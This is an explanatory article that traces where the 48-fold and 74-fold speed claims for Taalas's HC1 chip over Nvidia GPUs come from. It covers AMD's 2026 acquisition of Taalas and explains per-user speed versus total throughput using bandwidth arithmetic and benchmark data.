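# How much faster are Taalas chips than Nvidia GPUs? The 48-fold and 74-fold claims of 2026

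## The chip, the purchase and the measures of speed

Taalas, a small chip company in Toronto, claims that its first chip runs a language model 73 times as fast as Nvidia's H200. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (6 August 2026) repeated the claim, and Gerke's *74-mal schneller als Nvidia*, published the same month on the German site Hardwareluxx, gave the figure as 74 in its headline. Notebookcheck reported Taalas's figures for a comparison with a newer Nvidia chip, the B200. In that comparison, Taalas's chip produced 16,960 tokens per second (a token is a short word or a piece of one) and the B200 produced 353, a 48-fold difference.

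The H200 and the B200 are GPUs, graphics processors that have become the standard chips for AI in data centres. The comparison concerns inference, which means running a trained model. All three multiples are based on one chart that Taalas published in February 2026, covering a single small model.

### Taalas and the HC1

Ljubisa Bajic, Lejla Bajic and Drago Ignjatovic founded Taalas in 2023. All three came from Tenstorrent, an AI-chip company that Ljubisa Bajic had also founded, and had worked at AMD before that, according to The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference*, published the day Taalas first showed its chip. Ljubisa Bajic led the design of combined CPU and GPU chips at AMD, with a year at Nvidia in between. Lejla Bajic came to AMD through ATI, the Canadian graphics company that AMD bought in 2006. That purchase also gave AMD its presence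 in the Toronto area, as BetaKit notes. In 2026, AMD was therefore buying a company run by its former engineers and based close to its own offices.

Taalas had 25 employees at its launch in February 2026. The Next Platform reported that it had raised over $200 million in three rounds and spent only about $30 million of that on research and development. By August it had raised about $219 million, including $169 million from a financing announced earlier in the year, according to Jon Peddie Research's *AMD buys Taalas and a very different idea about AI inference*.

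The HC1 runs only one model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small, openly available language model from Meta with about 8 billion parameters. (DeepSeek R1, a larger open model that Taalas also uses in its comparisons, has 671 billion.) An ordinary AI processor keeps a model in memory as data, so its owner can load a different one. Taalas instead builds the model into the circuits when the chip is made, so a different model needs a different chip. Taalas says that changing the model alters only two of the chip's hundred or so layers and takes about two months. The HC1 also has some ordinary rewritable memory, which leaves room for fine-tuning, meaning small adjustments to a model after its main training. SiliconANGLE's statement that a finished part runs its own model "and nothing else" is therefore slightly too strong. The chip is large, at 815 square millimetres with 53 billion transistors, and TSMC makes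 it on a 6-nanometre process that is several years old. Taalas plans a second generation, the HC2, for models of about 20 billion parameters per chip.

### The purchase

AMD (2026) announced on 6 August that it had agreed to buy Taalas, subject to regulatory approval, but did not disclose the price. The announcement mentions "breakthrough inference performance and efficiency" but gives no speed multiple. The 73-fold and 74-fold figures in that month's news are Taalas's own from February, and AMD did not endorse them.

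AMD said it would include the technology in its plans for future AI chips and develop systems that combine it with Instinct, AMD's line of data-centre GPUs and its main product against Nvidia. Jon Peddie Research observed that AMD is not presenting Taalas as a replacement for Instinct. xpu.pub listed some possibilities: AMD might keep the engineers and scrap the chip, sell Taalas chips as an alternative to Instinct, or divide the work of a single model between a GPU and a Taalas chip. On 20 November, after the deal was done, LeMagIT's *Puces IA* (2026) still said it was unknown how AMD would fit the technology in with its other products.

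AMD said on 17 November that the purchase was complete. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) puts the price at about $2.9 billion in cash and stock, citing the quarterly report AMD had filed that month. Webrazzi's *AMD, yapay zeka çipi girişimi Taalas'ı yaklaşık 2,9 milyar dolara satın aldı* (2026) gives the same total. Up to about $1.4 billion of it depends on certain conditions. AMD pays the other $1.5 billion or so in any case, which is about seven times what investors had put into the company.

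That sum does not show that AMD endorsed a 48-fold or 74-fold advantage. Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization* argues that AMD was also paying for the two-month route from a finished model to a finished chip, and for the team. AMD faced competitive pressure too, because Nvidia had agreed in December 2025 to license the technology of Groq, another maker of fast inference chips, in a deal reported at $20 billion.

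### How a language model writes an answer

A language model reads and writes text as tokens. A page of 500 English words is about 650 to 700 tokens. The model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are fixed by training. The "parameters" in a model's description are roughly the same thing. To produce one token, the chip runs the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions that uses essentially all of the weights, and gets a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again for the next token.

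Answering a question has two stages. In prefill, the chip reads the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process all of it together, limited by how fast it can do arithmetic. In decode, the chip writes the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the one before. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes through the weights. Prefill accounts for most of the pause before the first word appears. Decode determines how fast the rest arrives, and the speeds in this dispute are decode speeds.

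On a GPU, decode runs into a problem that has little to do with arithmetic. The weights of Llama 3.1 8B, at the usual 16 bits (2 bytes) each, fill about 16 gigabytes. That is far more than fits in the small, fast memory on the processor itself, so a data-centre GPU keeps them in high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted right beside the processor. For every token the GPU has to fetch the weights from there again. How quickly it can do so is its memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, and this puts a ceiling on the speed for a single user:

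tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ size of the weights

A hypothetical GPU that reads 1,600 gigabytes per second, slower than the ones in Taalas's chart, would need a hundredth of a second to read 16 gigabytes of weights. It therefore could not write more than 100 tokens per second for one user, however fast its arithmetic was. This is what xpu.pub means by a GPU getting "bogged down loading weights" in decode. Taalas's design avoids this step by building the weights into the chip's circuits.

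Quantization can raise the ceiling by storing each weight with fewer bits. At 4 bits, the same model takes up 4 gigabytes, and the invented GPU could reach 400 tokens per second. But fewer bits mean coarser rounding, which changes the model slightly and can make its answers worse. A fair comparison of two chips therefore has to account for how many bits each uses.

Besides the weights, the chip has to store intermediate results known as keys and values. The model computes these while processing each token, and every later token will need them, so the chip keeps them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them each time. The cache grows with every token of prompt and answer, and the chip reads it along with the weights at every step. It hardly matters for a short question, but with a long document it can take up a lot of memory and slow the writing down. Each user needs a separate cache because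 each has a different text.

The weights, by contrast, are the same for every user, so GPU operators collect requests from many users into a batch and process them together. With 100 requests in its batch, the invented GPU still reads the 16 gigabytes of weights once per step, but each step yields 100 tokens, one for each user. Each answer slows down only a little, and the chip produces up to 100 times as much text. Extra users add very little to the operator's costs until their caches fill the memory or take too long to read, or the arithmetic becomes the bottleneck.

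### Two meanings of "faster"

Because of batching, a chip has two different speeds. Tokens per second per user is the rate at which one person's answer appears. Total throughput is the number of tokens the chip produces per second for all users together. Suppose chip A serves one user at a time at 1,000 tokens per second, while chip B, the invented GPU with its full batch, serves 100 users at 100 tokens per second each. Assume also that every answer is 500 tokens long and that prefill takes no time.

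| | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Users at once | 1 | 100 |
| Tokens per second per user | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total throughput, tokens per second | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Time to write one answer | 0.5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Time until 100 waiting users all have answers | 50 seconds | 5 seconds |

Suppose chip A answers people one at a time and finishes each answer ten times sooner than chip B, while chip B works on many answers at once and finishes ten times as many per second. An advertisement could correctly call either chip ten times faster. Which measure matters depends on how many people are waiting. If there are fewer than ten, chip A answers them all before chip B finishes its first answer, but if there are more than ten, the last person in line would get an answer sooner from chip B.

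Speed per user matters to someone watching an answer appear. It also matters when a program works through a long task in steps, because each step has to wait for the one before. For a company that serves millions of people, total throughput matters at least as much, because it determines how many chips the company has to buy. Buying more chips raises total throughput more easily than speed per user. Ten copies of chip B give ten times the total throughput, but each user still gets 100 tokens per second unless the operator splits the model across several chips so that each has less to read.

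According to The Next Platform, a GPU's operator can serve fewer users at once to give them quicker responses, or serve more users to make tokens cheaper but answers slower. A B200 therefore runs Llama 3.1 8B at a range of speeds, and anyone who compares it with another chip has picked one point in that range, whether or not they say which.

The figures of 48, 73 and 74 are ratios of speed per user. Futurum reports Taalas's figure as roughly 17,000 tokens per second per user, but SiliconANGLE and Notebookcheck write only "tokens per second", which could also mean the output of the whole chip. On that reading, one HC1 would do the work of 48 B200s, but Taalas's chart contains no measurement of that.

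## Where the figures 48, 73 and 74 come from

Taalas published the chart in February 2026, when it introduced the HC1. *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic's launch announcement, used it to support the claim that the chip reaches 17,000 tokens per second per user, and the company also put it on its product page. The chart has one bar each for the HC1, Nvidia's H200 and B200, and Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras, three companies that build their own chips for fast inference. Each bar shows tokens per second per user on Llama 3.1 8B.

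The caption gives the text length as "1k/1k", meaning a prompt of 1,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000 tokens, each about a page and a half of English. The chart has no results for longer texts.

### The bars and the multiples

The table below lists the six speeds and how long each chip would take, at that speed, to write a 1,000-token answer. The last column shows the HC1's speed, 16,960, divided by the other chip's speed.

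| Chip | Tokens per second per user | Time to write 1,000 tokens | HC1's speed multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taalas HC1 | 16,960 | 0.06 seconds | |
| Cerebras | 1,981 | 0.5 seconds | 8.6 |
| SambaNova | about 916 | 1.1 seconds | about 18.5 |
| Groq | probably 594 | 1.7 seconds | 28.6 |
| Nvidia B200 | 353 | 2.8 seconds | 48.0 |
| Nvidia H200 | about 230 | 4.3 seconds | 73.7 |

Notebookcheck's *Taalas HC1* (Werner, 2026) reports the figures for the HC1 and the B200. ITdaily's *28 times faster than Nvidia B200* gives the same 16,960 for the HC1 and lists Cerebras at 1,981. The H200's speed, "around 230", comes from heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*.

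The SambaNova and Groq rows are less certain. heise online lists SambaNova at 916, Groq at 609 and Cerebras at 1,936, and credits these numbers to Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking firm. Its Cerebras figure is about 2% below ITdaily's 1,981, so heise online may have taken its numbers directly from Artificial Analysis instead of from Taalas's chart. If so, the SambaNova bar could also differ from 916 by a few percent. The Cerebras bar is more likely 1,981, because some later reports put the HC1 at 8.5 times Cerebras's speed, and 16,960 divided by 1,981 is 8.56, while dividing by 1,936 gives 8.76. The 594 for Groq is inferred from an apparent error in ITdaily's article.

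The two Nvidia rows produce the multiples in the headlines:

16,960 ÷ 353 = 48.0 (against the B200)

16,960 ÷ 230 = 73.7 (against the H200)

Both divisions use the same HC1 result on the same model, so the claims of "48 times" and "74 times" differ only because they compare the chip with different Nvidia GPUs. The B200 is newer than the H200 and about 1.5 times as fast on this chart, so the HC1's lead over the B200 is smaller by that factor.

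The gap between 73 and 74 is smaller still. Both figures could come from 73.7, rounded to 74 or cut to 73 by dropping the decimals. Alternatively, the H200's bar may show 233, the number in the title of an early 2026 forum thread, *Taalas HC1*. Dividing 17,000 by 233 gives 73.0, and heise online's "around 230" could be 233 rounded. The two readings of the bar differ by about 1%.

None of these three multiples is in the text of Taalas's announcement. Bajic wrote there that the chip is "nearly 10X faster than the current state of the art" and that Taalas's approach in general is an order of magnitude faster than running a model as software. The "state of the art" must be Cerebras, the fastest competitor on the chart. CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) likewise says that the HC1 is about ten times faster than the Cerebras chip. The chart supports 8.6, so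 "nearly 10X" is generous rounding. *Taalas HC1*, in the newsletter The Kaitchup, whose author had worked for Taalas as a contractor, gives a more cautious figure of 8.

So Taalas's own headline number in February was the smallest multiple on its chart, the one against its fastest competitor. The larger multiples come from comparisons with slower chips.

### Who measured the speeds

According to a source note under the chart, Taalas measured the HC1 in its own labs, and the figures for Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras come from Artificial Analysis. The wording for the GPUs, "Nvidia Baseline (H200), B200 measured by Taalas", is ambiguous. It may mean that Nvidia supplied the H200 figure and Taalas measured the B200, or that Taalas measured both and "Nvidia baseline" refers to the Nvidia chips used for comparison.

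The punctuation slightly supports the first reading. Taalas's product page prints the note in a different order, with the model's name first: "Model Llama 3.1 8B, Nvidia Baseline (H200), B200 measured by Taalas". "Measured by Taalas" cannot apply to the model's name, so it does not apply to everything before it in the list, and it may apply to the B200 alone. But the comma is weak evidence, because the note is punctuated loosely and lists the model's name as if it were a source.

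Journalists gave different sources for the H200's speed. heise online attributed it to "Nvidia's own baseline data". ServeTheHome's *AMD to Acquire Taalas for Model Specific AI Inference Chips*, which reprinted the chart on the day of AMD's announcement, said that Taalas itself measured the figures for all the competing chips. That contradicts the source note for Groq, SambaNova and Cerebras, but it might be right for the H200.

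How far each multiple can be trusted depends partly on who measured the GPU's speed. For the 48-fold figure, Taalas says it measured both its own chip and the GPU. A company that tests a competitor's product has little reason to spend weeks tuning it, even if it reports the result honestly. The 74-fold figure may be based on a GPU speed from Nvidia, which would rule out a careless test by Taalas. Even so, an H200 might be able to exceed 230, because Taalas would still have chosen which Nvidia figure to use, and a "baseline" is more often a starting point than a record. The note has no link or date for the 230 figure. It also omits how many users each GPU was serving, how many bits it used per weight and what software it ran, all of which can change a GPU's speed per user considerably.

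The Cerebras bar is easier to check. When Cerebras opened its service in August 2024, it advertised 1,800 tokens per second for this same model, and Willison (2024), in *Cerebras Inference*, got 1,833 from the company's public chat demo. Taalas's chart has Cerebras at 1,981, somewhat above what Cerebras had claimed, so Taalas did not make its strongest competitor look slow. The Cerebras chip is also far bigger than the HC1. Willison noted that it is 57 times the size of an Nvidia H100, a GPU of the same generation as the H200.

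When the HC1 launched, heise online noted that no independent measurements of its speed existed yet. Several reporters tried Taalas's public chatbot and saw readings of about 16,000 tokens per second, which makes the order of magnitude of the HC1's bar credible.

### A 28-fold figure in February

ITdaily reported the launch under a headline with a different multiple, 28, which compares the HC1 with the B200. The article gives the B200's speed as 594 tokens per second, and the HC1's 16,960 is 28.6 times that. Werner gives 353 for the same GPU, a figure also credited to Taalas.

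The figure of 594 almost certainly belongs to Groq, which The Kaitchup puts at about 600 tokens per second per user and heise online at 609. ITdaily attributes its figures to Taalas, and its numbers for the HC1 and Cerebras match the chart, which suggests that someone read the wrong bar. A B200 speed of 353 also gives the 48-fold figure exactly, while 594 would leave it unexplained.

*Taalas HC1* (2026), on the small site Intelligibberish, lists the B200 at about 594 and, two sentences later, Groq at 600. The site probably listed Groq's speed twice, by combining an article that mislabeled it as the B200's with another that labeled it correctly. It is less likely that the two chips are almost equally fast.

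ITdaily's error made Taalas's lead over Nvidia look smaller than the chart shows. The article was more careful than most in warning readers that the figures were Taalas's own and that the B200 is faster in some scenarios and with some models.

### The multiples in the news of AMD's purchase

When AMD announced the purchase in August, news sites went back to the February numbers. SiliconANGLE gave the most detail, enough for a reader to trace the claim. It cited a February statement by Taalas that the HC1 ran Llama 3.1 8B 73 times as fast as an H200, and wrote that the chip did so "at one-tenth the power". Bajic's announcement keeps those two claims apart. He pairs the tenfold saving in power with the "nearly 10X" gain in speed over the state of the art, and does not mention the H200 there. The forum thread from early 2026 had already combined 73 times the speed with a tenth of the power in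 its title.

CBINEWS's *AMD收购Taalas* (2026) made the same claim in Chinese a day after SiliconANGLE. It follows SiliconANGLE's article nearly paragraph by paragraph, including the 1.5% rise in AMD's share price, so it is not an independent source for the figure of 73.

Some reports gave the 48-fold figure with less context. 凤凰网's *AMD出手收购Taalas* (2026), another Chinese report of 7 August, put the HC1 at about 48 times the speed of "Nvidia GPUs" and 8.5 times that of Cerebras's accelerator. It named Llama 3.1 8B but no particular GPU, and attributed the result to preliminary benchmarks without saying whose. It did include the words "at the time", which were useful because the comparison was six months old by then. In October, Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) repeated both multiples and again wrote only "Nvidia's GPUs". The plural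 is wrong on Taalas's own numbers, because the multiple is 48 for the B200 and 74 for the H200.

The Turkish site DonanımHaber gave its article *Devrim niteliğinde! AMD, yapay zeka modellerini silikona taşıyor* two headlines. The one on the page begins with "Revolutionary!", and the one for links on social media begins with "48 times faster than Nvidia!" A summary line mentions much higher speeds "in certain AI models". Gerke's headline on Hardwareluxx includes "74 times faster than Nvidia". Someone who saw only the headlines with 48 and 74 could not have known that the figures refer to different GPUs, or that both rest on one small model.

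| Report | Multiple | Compared with | Model | Credited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITdaily, February | 28 | B200, probably with Groq's speed | Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas |
| Werner, March | 48 (as 16,960 and 353) | B200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas |
| SiliconANGLE, August | 73 | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas |
| CBINEWS, August | 73 | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas |
| 凤凰网, August | 48 | "Nvidia GPUs" | Llama 3.1 8B | "preliminary benchmarks" |
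| DonanımHaber, headline for shared links | 48 | "Nvidia" | none | nobody |
| Gerke, headline | 74 | "Nvidia" | none | nobody |
| Nexithon Technologies, October | 48 | "Nvidia's GPUs" | Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas |

Taalas's February chart can't be used to compare the HC1 with the fastest inference hardware Nvidia was offering when AMD bought Taalas. Nvidia unveiled an inference chip in March 2026 that uses technology it had licensed from Groq, according to SiliconANGLE. The chart has no bar for that chip. It does have one for the hardware Groq was already running, and it shows the HC1 to be about 28 times as fast.

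Several reports also left out Taalas's own caveat. A few paragraphs below the chart, Bajic wrote that the HC1 stores the model's weights in 3 and 6 bits and that this makes its answers somewhat worse than a GPU's. heise online included this in its launch report. SiliconANGLE, CBINEWS and 凤凰网 left it out in August, and so did ServeTheHome, although it kept the words "per user".

One claim from that week does not fit the chart. 권 (2026), in *AMD, AI 추론용 맞춤칩 스타트업 '탈라스' 인수…엔비디아 추격* on the Korean site iNews24, wrote that Taalas says its chips can produce results thousands of times faster than existing GPUs. The phrase probably comes from CNBC, which the article cites among its sources. Slashdot's *AMD Buys AI Chip Startup Taalas* quotes the CNBC report, which also attributes to Taalas the claim of output "thousands of times faster than a traditional GPU" for specific models.

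For the HC1 to be even 1,000 times as fast as a GPU, the GPU would have to generate no more than 17 tokens per second. The slower of the two GPUs on Taalas's chart generates about 230. If "thousands" means at least two thousand, the claim is about 27 times the largest multiple the chart supports. CNBC may have got the claim directly from the company. Bajic's announcement does contain the words "thousands of times", but they describe how much slower it is to read from memory outside a chip than from memory on it.

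## How fast Nvidia GPUs run the same model

Taalas's chart gives the H200 about 230 tokens per second and the B200 353. Both numbers are close to the calculated speed of a single GPU that serves one person and stores Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits per weight. Taalas probably used those settings, though it has not published them. They affect the multiples of 48 and 74 because the same GPUs can write faster for one person with other settings. When the GPUs serve many people at once, the best published totals per GPU roughly match or exceed the HC1's 16,960 tokens per second.

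### The limit for one user

A GPU's top speed for one user is its memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model's weights. Llama 3.1 8B's weights take up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Nvidia lists the H200's memory bandwidth as 4.8 terabytes (4,800 gigabytes) per second. The B200's is about 8 terabytes per second. *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPU Explained*, by the GPU rental company Spheron, lists the same figure for the GB300, a later product in the B200's Blackwell generation.

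H200: 4,800 ÷ 16 = 300 tokens per second

B200: 8,000 ÷ 16 = 500 tokens per second

The arithmetic hardly affects the speed here. Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, so a token takes about 16 billion operations. An H200 can do nearly 1,000 trillion of them per second at 16 bits. (Nvidia's specification lists 1,979 trillion, but that assumes the chip can skip half of the weights because they are zero.) The H200 could finish the arithmetic for one token in about 16 microseconds, but it needs 3,333 microseconds to read the weights, so its arithmetic circuits are idle more than 99% of the time.

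The GPU also has to read the KV cache, which for this model takes about 131 kilobytes per token at 16 bits. Taalas's chart uses a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer, so the cache reaches 0.26 gigabytes by the end of the answer. That is less than 2% of the size of the weights, which is small enough to leave out of the formula for a single user at these lengths.

### Which settings produce 230 and 353

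The H200 reaches 77% of its limit and the B200 reaches 71%. Some shortfall is normal because a GPU also spends time starting each step of the calculation, moving intermediate results and picking the next token.

With 8-bit weights, the limits would be twice as high, and the two GPUs would have reached only 38% and 35% of them. At 4 bits, they would have reached less than 20%. Either result would be poor for such a simple job, so 16 bits is the most likely setting. Other settings are possible, because a GPU with faster settings could also have given each user 353 tokens per second while serving dozens of people.

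Nvidia's own measurements support the simpler explanation. The documentation for TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models, includes a test of Llama 3.1 8B on one H200 at 16 bits. Under the lightest load, Nvidia measured 5 to 6 milliseconds per token, or about 170 to 200 tokens per second for each user. The test used an older version of the software and generated some answers at the same time, so a single user with newer software might well get 230 tokens per second.

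Nvidia's *Performance*, part of a guide to benchmarking the ready-to-run models that the company distributes, lists 227 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B with one user, and 215 with a later version of the software. The first number is an even closer match for heise online's "around 230", so it may be the "Nvidia Baseline" in the chart's source note. Of the four kinds of GPU in the guide's test machines, only the H200 has enough bandwidth to reach 227 on one chip at 16 bits. The older H100, at 3.35 terabytes per second, could reach only about 209. But an H100 with 8-bit weights could also have produced the 227 figure, so the match alone proves nothing.

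If this reconstruction is right, Taalas ran the B200 nearly as close to its limit as the H200 figure is to the H200's limit, so the test didn't severely slow the B200. But someone who wanted the fastest possible answer from a B200 wouldn't run it this way.

### How to make one answer faster

The simplest change is to store the weights with fewer bits, which can make the answers worse but gives the GPU less to read.

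| Bits per weight | Size of the weights | H200 limit | B200 limit | HC1's 16,960 ÷ B200 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 GB | 300 | 500 | 34 |
| 8 | 8 GB | 600 | 1,000 | 17 |
| 4 | 4 GB | 1,200 | 2,000 | 8.5 |

At 4 bits, even a perfectly efficient B200 would therefore be 8.5 times slower than the HC1 if it generated only one token each time it read the weights.

A real B200 would fall further behind. At 353 tokens per second, it takes 2.83 milliseconds per token, and the weights account for 2 milliseconds of that. Storing the weights at 4 bits would cut their share to 0.5 milliseconds. The speed would then rise to 750 tokens per second if the other 0.83 milliseconds stayed the same, or to about 1,400 if they shrank in proportion. The actual speed would probably be closer to 750, since much of the 0.83 milliseconds doesn't depend on the size of the weights.

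Measurements on a larger model also suggest caution, because halving the bits per weight came nowhere near doubling total throughput. SemiAnalysis' *Llama 3.3 70B · B200 · Precision Comparison* compares 4-bit with 8-bit weights on a B200 that serves several users. The 4-bit version had 35% more total throughput when each user got 76 tokens per second, but only 13% more at 108 tokens per second per user. The test doesn't show what would happen with a single user.

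Speculative decoding can produce more than one token each time the GPU reads the large model's weights. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens. The large model then checks them in one pass, as in prefill, because the draft provides the whole sequence in advance. It keeps the drafted tokens up to the first one it rejects, then generates the next token itself. The standard acceptance rule preserves the large model's output quality because the large model determines whether to accept or replace each drafted token.

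How much this helps depends on how often the small model guesses right. Suppose it drafts *k* tokens and each has the same chance *a* of passing the check. Then each pass of the large model yields on average

(1 − a^(k+1)) ÷ (1 − a) tokens

With four drafted tokens and a 70% chance of accepting each, the large model produces an average of 2.8 tokens per pass. But drafting also takes time. If the small model has an eighth as many weights as the large one, drafting four tokens increases the amount of weight data read by half, so the speedup is 2.8 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.85 times. At a 50% chance the speedup is only 1.3 times, and at 90% it is 2.7 times. Predictable text such as computer code tends to be at the upper end. Drafting time is a handicap for a model as small as Llama 3.1 8B, because it is hard to find a much smaller model that still guesses well.

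Some newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, have extra layers that do the drafting with less compute. In Nvidia's published benchmark data from May 2026, eight H200s running DeepSeek-V4-Pro with this kind of drafting gave each of four users about 61 tokens per second after a prompt of roughly 8,000 tokens. That is a useful reference speed for a very large model, but it doesn't show how much drafting would speed up Llama 3.1 8B, which has no such layers.

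An operator can also split the model over several GPUs. Each GPU holds and reads only its own slice of every layer, so eight GPUs together have eight times the bandwidth of one. But they have to exchange partial results twice in every layer, which for Llama 3.1 8B means 64 exchanges per token.

The TensorRT-LLM documentation gives an idea of how much these exchanges slow the GPUs. Llama 3.1 70B takes up about 141 gigabytes at 16 bits, which is all of an H200's memory. Even if the model fitted, a single H200 couldn't run it faster than 34 tokens per second. Split over four H200s, it took 15 milliseconds per token under light load, or about 67 tokens per second. That is about twice the limit for one GPU, but only 49% of the limit for four. In the same test, the 8B model on one H200 reached 67% of its limit.

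Eight B200s would take 0.25 milliseconds to read the weights of Llama 3.1 8B at 16 bits. Adding the other 0.83 milliseconds gives about 920 tokens per second, not counting time for the exchanges. The next table shows all of these estimates as multiples.

| B200 set-up | Tokens per second per user | HC1's speed multiple |
|---|---|---|
| As on Taalas's chart | 353 | 48 |
| 8-bit weights | 550 to 710 | 24 to 31 |
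| 4-bit weights | 750 to 1,400 | 12 to 23 |
| 16-bit weights, speculative decoding (70% chance) | about 650 | 26 |
| 16-bit weights, split over eight B200s | at most about 920 | at least 18 |
| 4-bit weights and speculative decoding | 1,400 to 2,600 | 6.5 to 12 |

The first row is measured, and the others are calculated from it. The last row is optimistic because it is based on the assumption that drafting helps a 4-bit model as much as a 16-bit one. The HC1 is well ahead in every row, but its lead is 48-fold only for the simplest set-up.

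The same method gives 540 to 920 tokens per second for an H200 with 4-bit weights, which would reduce the multiple from 74 to between 18 and 31.

### Many users at once

Operators rarely run a data-centre GPU for one user at a time, because batching requests greatly raises its total throughput. In an example from Nvidia, a server with eight H100s running Llama 2 70B answered fewer than one request per second when it processed them one at a time. When it batched requests and could take up to 2.5 seconds per response, it answered more than five per second. Taalas's chart probably shows GPUs serving one user at a time, which gives that user the highest speed but keeps total throughput at its lowest.

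For a batch, the time for one step is roughly

(weights + users × cache per user) ÷ memory bandwidth

and each step produces one token for every user. Take an H200 with 16-bit weights and 100 users, each halfway through a 1,000-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt. Each cache holds 1,500 tokens, or 0.2 gigabytes. The GPU reads 16 gigabytes of weights and about 20 gigabytes of caches per step, which takes 7.4 milliseconds. Every user gets at most about 135 tokens per second instead of 300, but the total rises from 300 to about 13,500.

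In this example, the GPU reads more cache data than weights once it serves more than about 80 users. Each user has a separate cache, so beyond that point each new user noticeably slows the others. Memory also limits the number of users. An H200 has 125 gigabytes left after storing the weights, enough for about 480 users with full-length caches.

Computation sets another limit. An H200 needs 16 microseconds of arithmetic per token, so calculating 200 tokens takes as long as reading the weights once. Real software gets less than the advertised arithmetic out of the chip, so it reaches this limit with fewer than 200 tokens. Prefill for new users also takes up time on the same circuits.

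The TensorRT-LLM documentation shows the trade-off on one H200 with 16-bit weights, 467-token prompts and 256-token answers. The number of answers in progress is an estimate from the other figures.

| New requests per second | Answers in progress | Tokens per second per user | Total throughput, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 3 | about 170 | 504 |
| 8 | about 14 | about 140 | 1,971 |
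| 16 | about 34 | about 110 | 3,809 |
| 32 | about 110 | about 60 | 7,025 |
| as many as possible | about 360 | about 28 | 10,121 |

From the first row to the last, each answer becomes six times slower while the total becomes 20 times larger. In the last row, the GPU is overloaded and users wait more than three seconds for the first word.

A comparison with the HC1 could use any of these rows. Per user, the HC1 is about 100 times as fast as the top row and about 600 times as fast as the bottom row. However, its 16,960 tokens per second are only 1.7 times the H200's total in the bottom row.

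SemiAnalysis found a steep trade-off on the B200 too. With Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits, raising the speed for each user from 76 to 108 tokens per second cut the GPU's total output from 5,971 to 3,099.

### Total throughput compared with the HC1

Another test in the TensorRT-LLM documentation is the closest match to Taalas's chart for total throughput. It uses the same model and the same 1,000-token prompts and answers. Nvidia sent requests to each GPU as fast as the GPU could take them. One B200 with 4-bit weights produced 31,948 tokens per second, and one H200 with 8-bit weights produced 17,538. These figures count only answer tokens.

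The Next Platform reports that the HC1 doesn't need batching to respond quickly. If it works on one answer at a time, its speed of 16,960 tokens per second is also roughly its total output. An H200 would then match that total, and a B200 would produce 1.9 times as much. The HC1's total could be higher if it can work on several answers at once. The GPU totals could be higher too, since they were measured with early 2025 software and Nvidia warns readers not to take them as peak performance.

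MLPerf, a set of industry benchmarks run by the consortium MLCommons, has more recent results under stricter rules. Companies submit measurements of their own systems. MLPerf added Llama 3.1 8B in September 2025, with the task of summarising news articles. The summaries must score at least 99% as high as those of the model at full 32-bit precision, so an entrant can't win by rounding the weights so coarsely that the model becomes useless.

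The test has three versions. In the offline version, all the articles are available from the start and only total throughput is measured. In the server version, requests arrive over time, the first token must appear within two seconds, and each user must get at least 10 tokens per second. The interactive version tightens these limits to half a second and 33 tokens per second.

Nvidia published the best results per GPU from the first round. Lambda, a cloud company, submitted a server with eight B200s in April 2026. Each GPU ran its own copy of the model with 4-bit weights and an 8-bit KV cache. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026) reported the latest round in mid-September 2026. Nvidia's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* lists a Cisco server from that round with eight B300s, the successor to the B200.

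| Round | GPU | Offline | Server | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | best result per GPU | 18,370 | 16,099 | 15,284 |
| April 2026 | B200 | 20,050 | 16,251 | 16,094 |
| September 2026 | B300 | 21,389 | 21,744 | 16,146 |

All figures are tokens per second for one GPU. For the two later rounds, they are the server's result divided by eight. Part of the progress came from software, and Lambda credits newer versions of Nvidia's software with up to 9% more output on identical hardware.

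In the interactive test, one B300 produced 16,146 tokens per second, about 5% less than the HC1. The HC1 delivers all its output to one person, while the B300's is enough for about 480 people at once at the required minimum of 33 tokens per second each. That minimum is roughly 25 words per second, several times faster than most people read.

The MLPerf figures are lower than the 31,948 tokens per second from the older test, despite newer software, mostly because MLPerf has the model summarize articles. A summary is much shorter than its article, so the GPU spends more of its time on prefill, which adds nothing to the token count. In the TensorRT-LLM test, the B200 produced 44,021 tokens per second with 128-token prompts and 2,048-token answers, but only 8,977 with 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers. MLPerf's results therefore understate how fast these GPUs would generate text at the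 prompt and answer lengths on Taalas's chart.

### What else Nvidia had by August 2026

The newest Nvidia chip in Taalas's chart is the B200. Nvidia announced the next generation, Blackwell Ultra, in March 2025 and had MLPerf results for it by September, five months before Taalas published the chart. The omission makes little difference to the speed of a single answer. Blackwell Ultra chips have 1.5 times the memory of a B200 and can do 1.5 times as much 4-bit arithmetic, but they read memory no faster, at 8 terabytes per second, so the limit for one user is still about 500 tokens per second at 16 bits.

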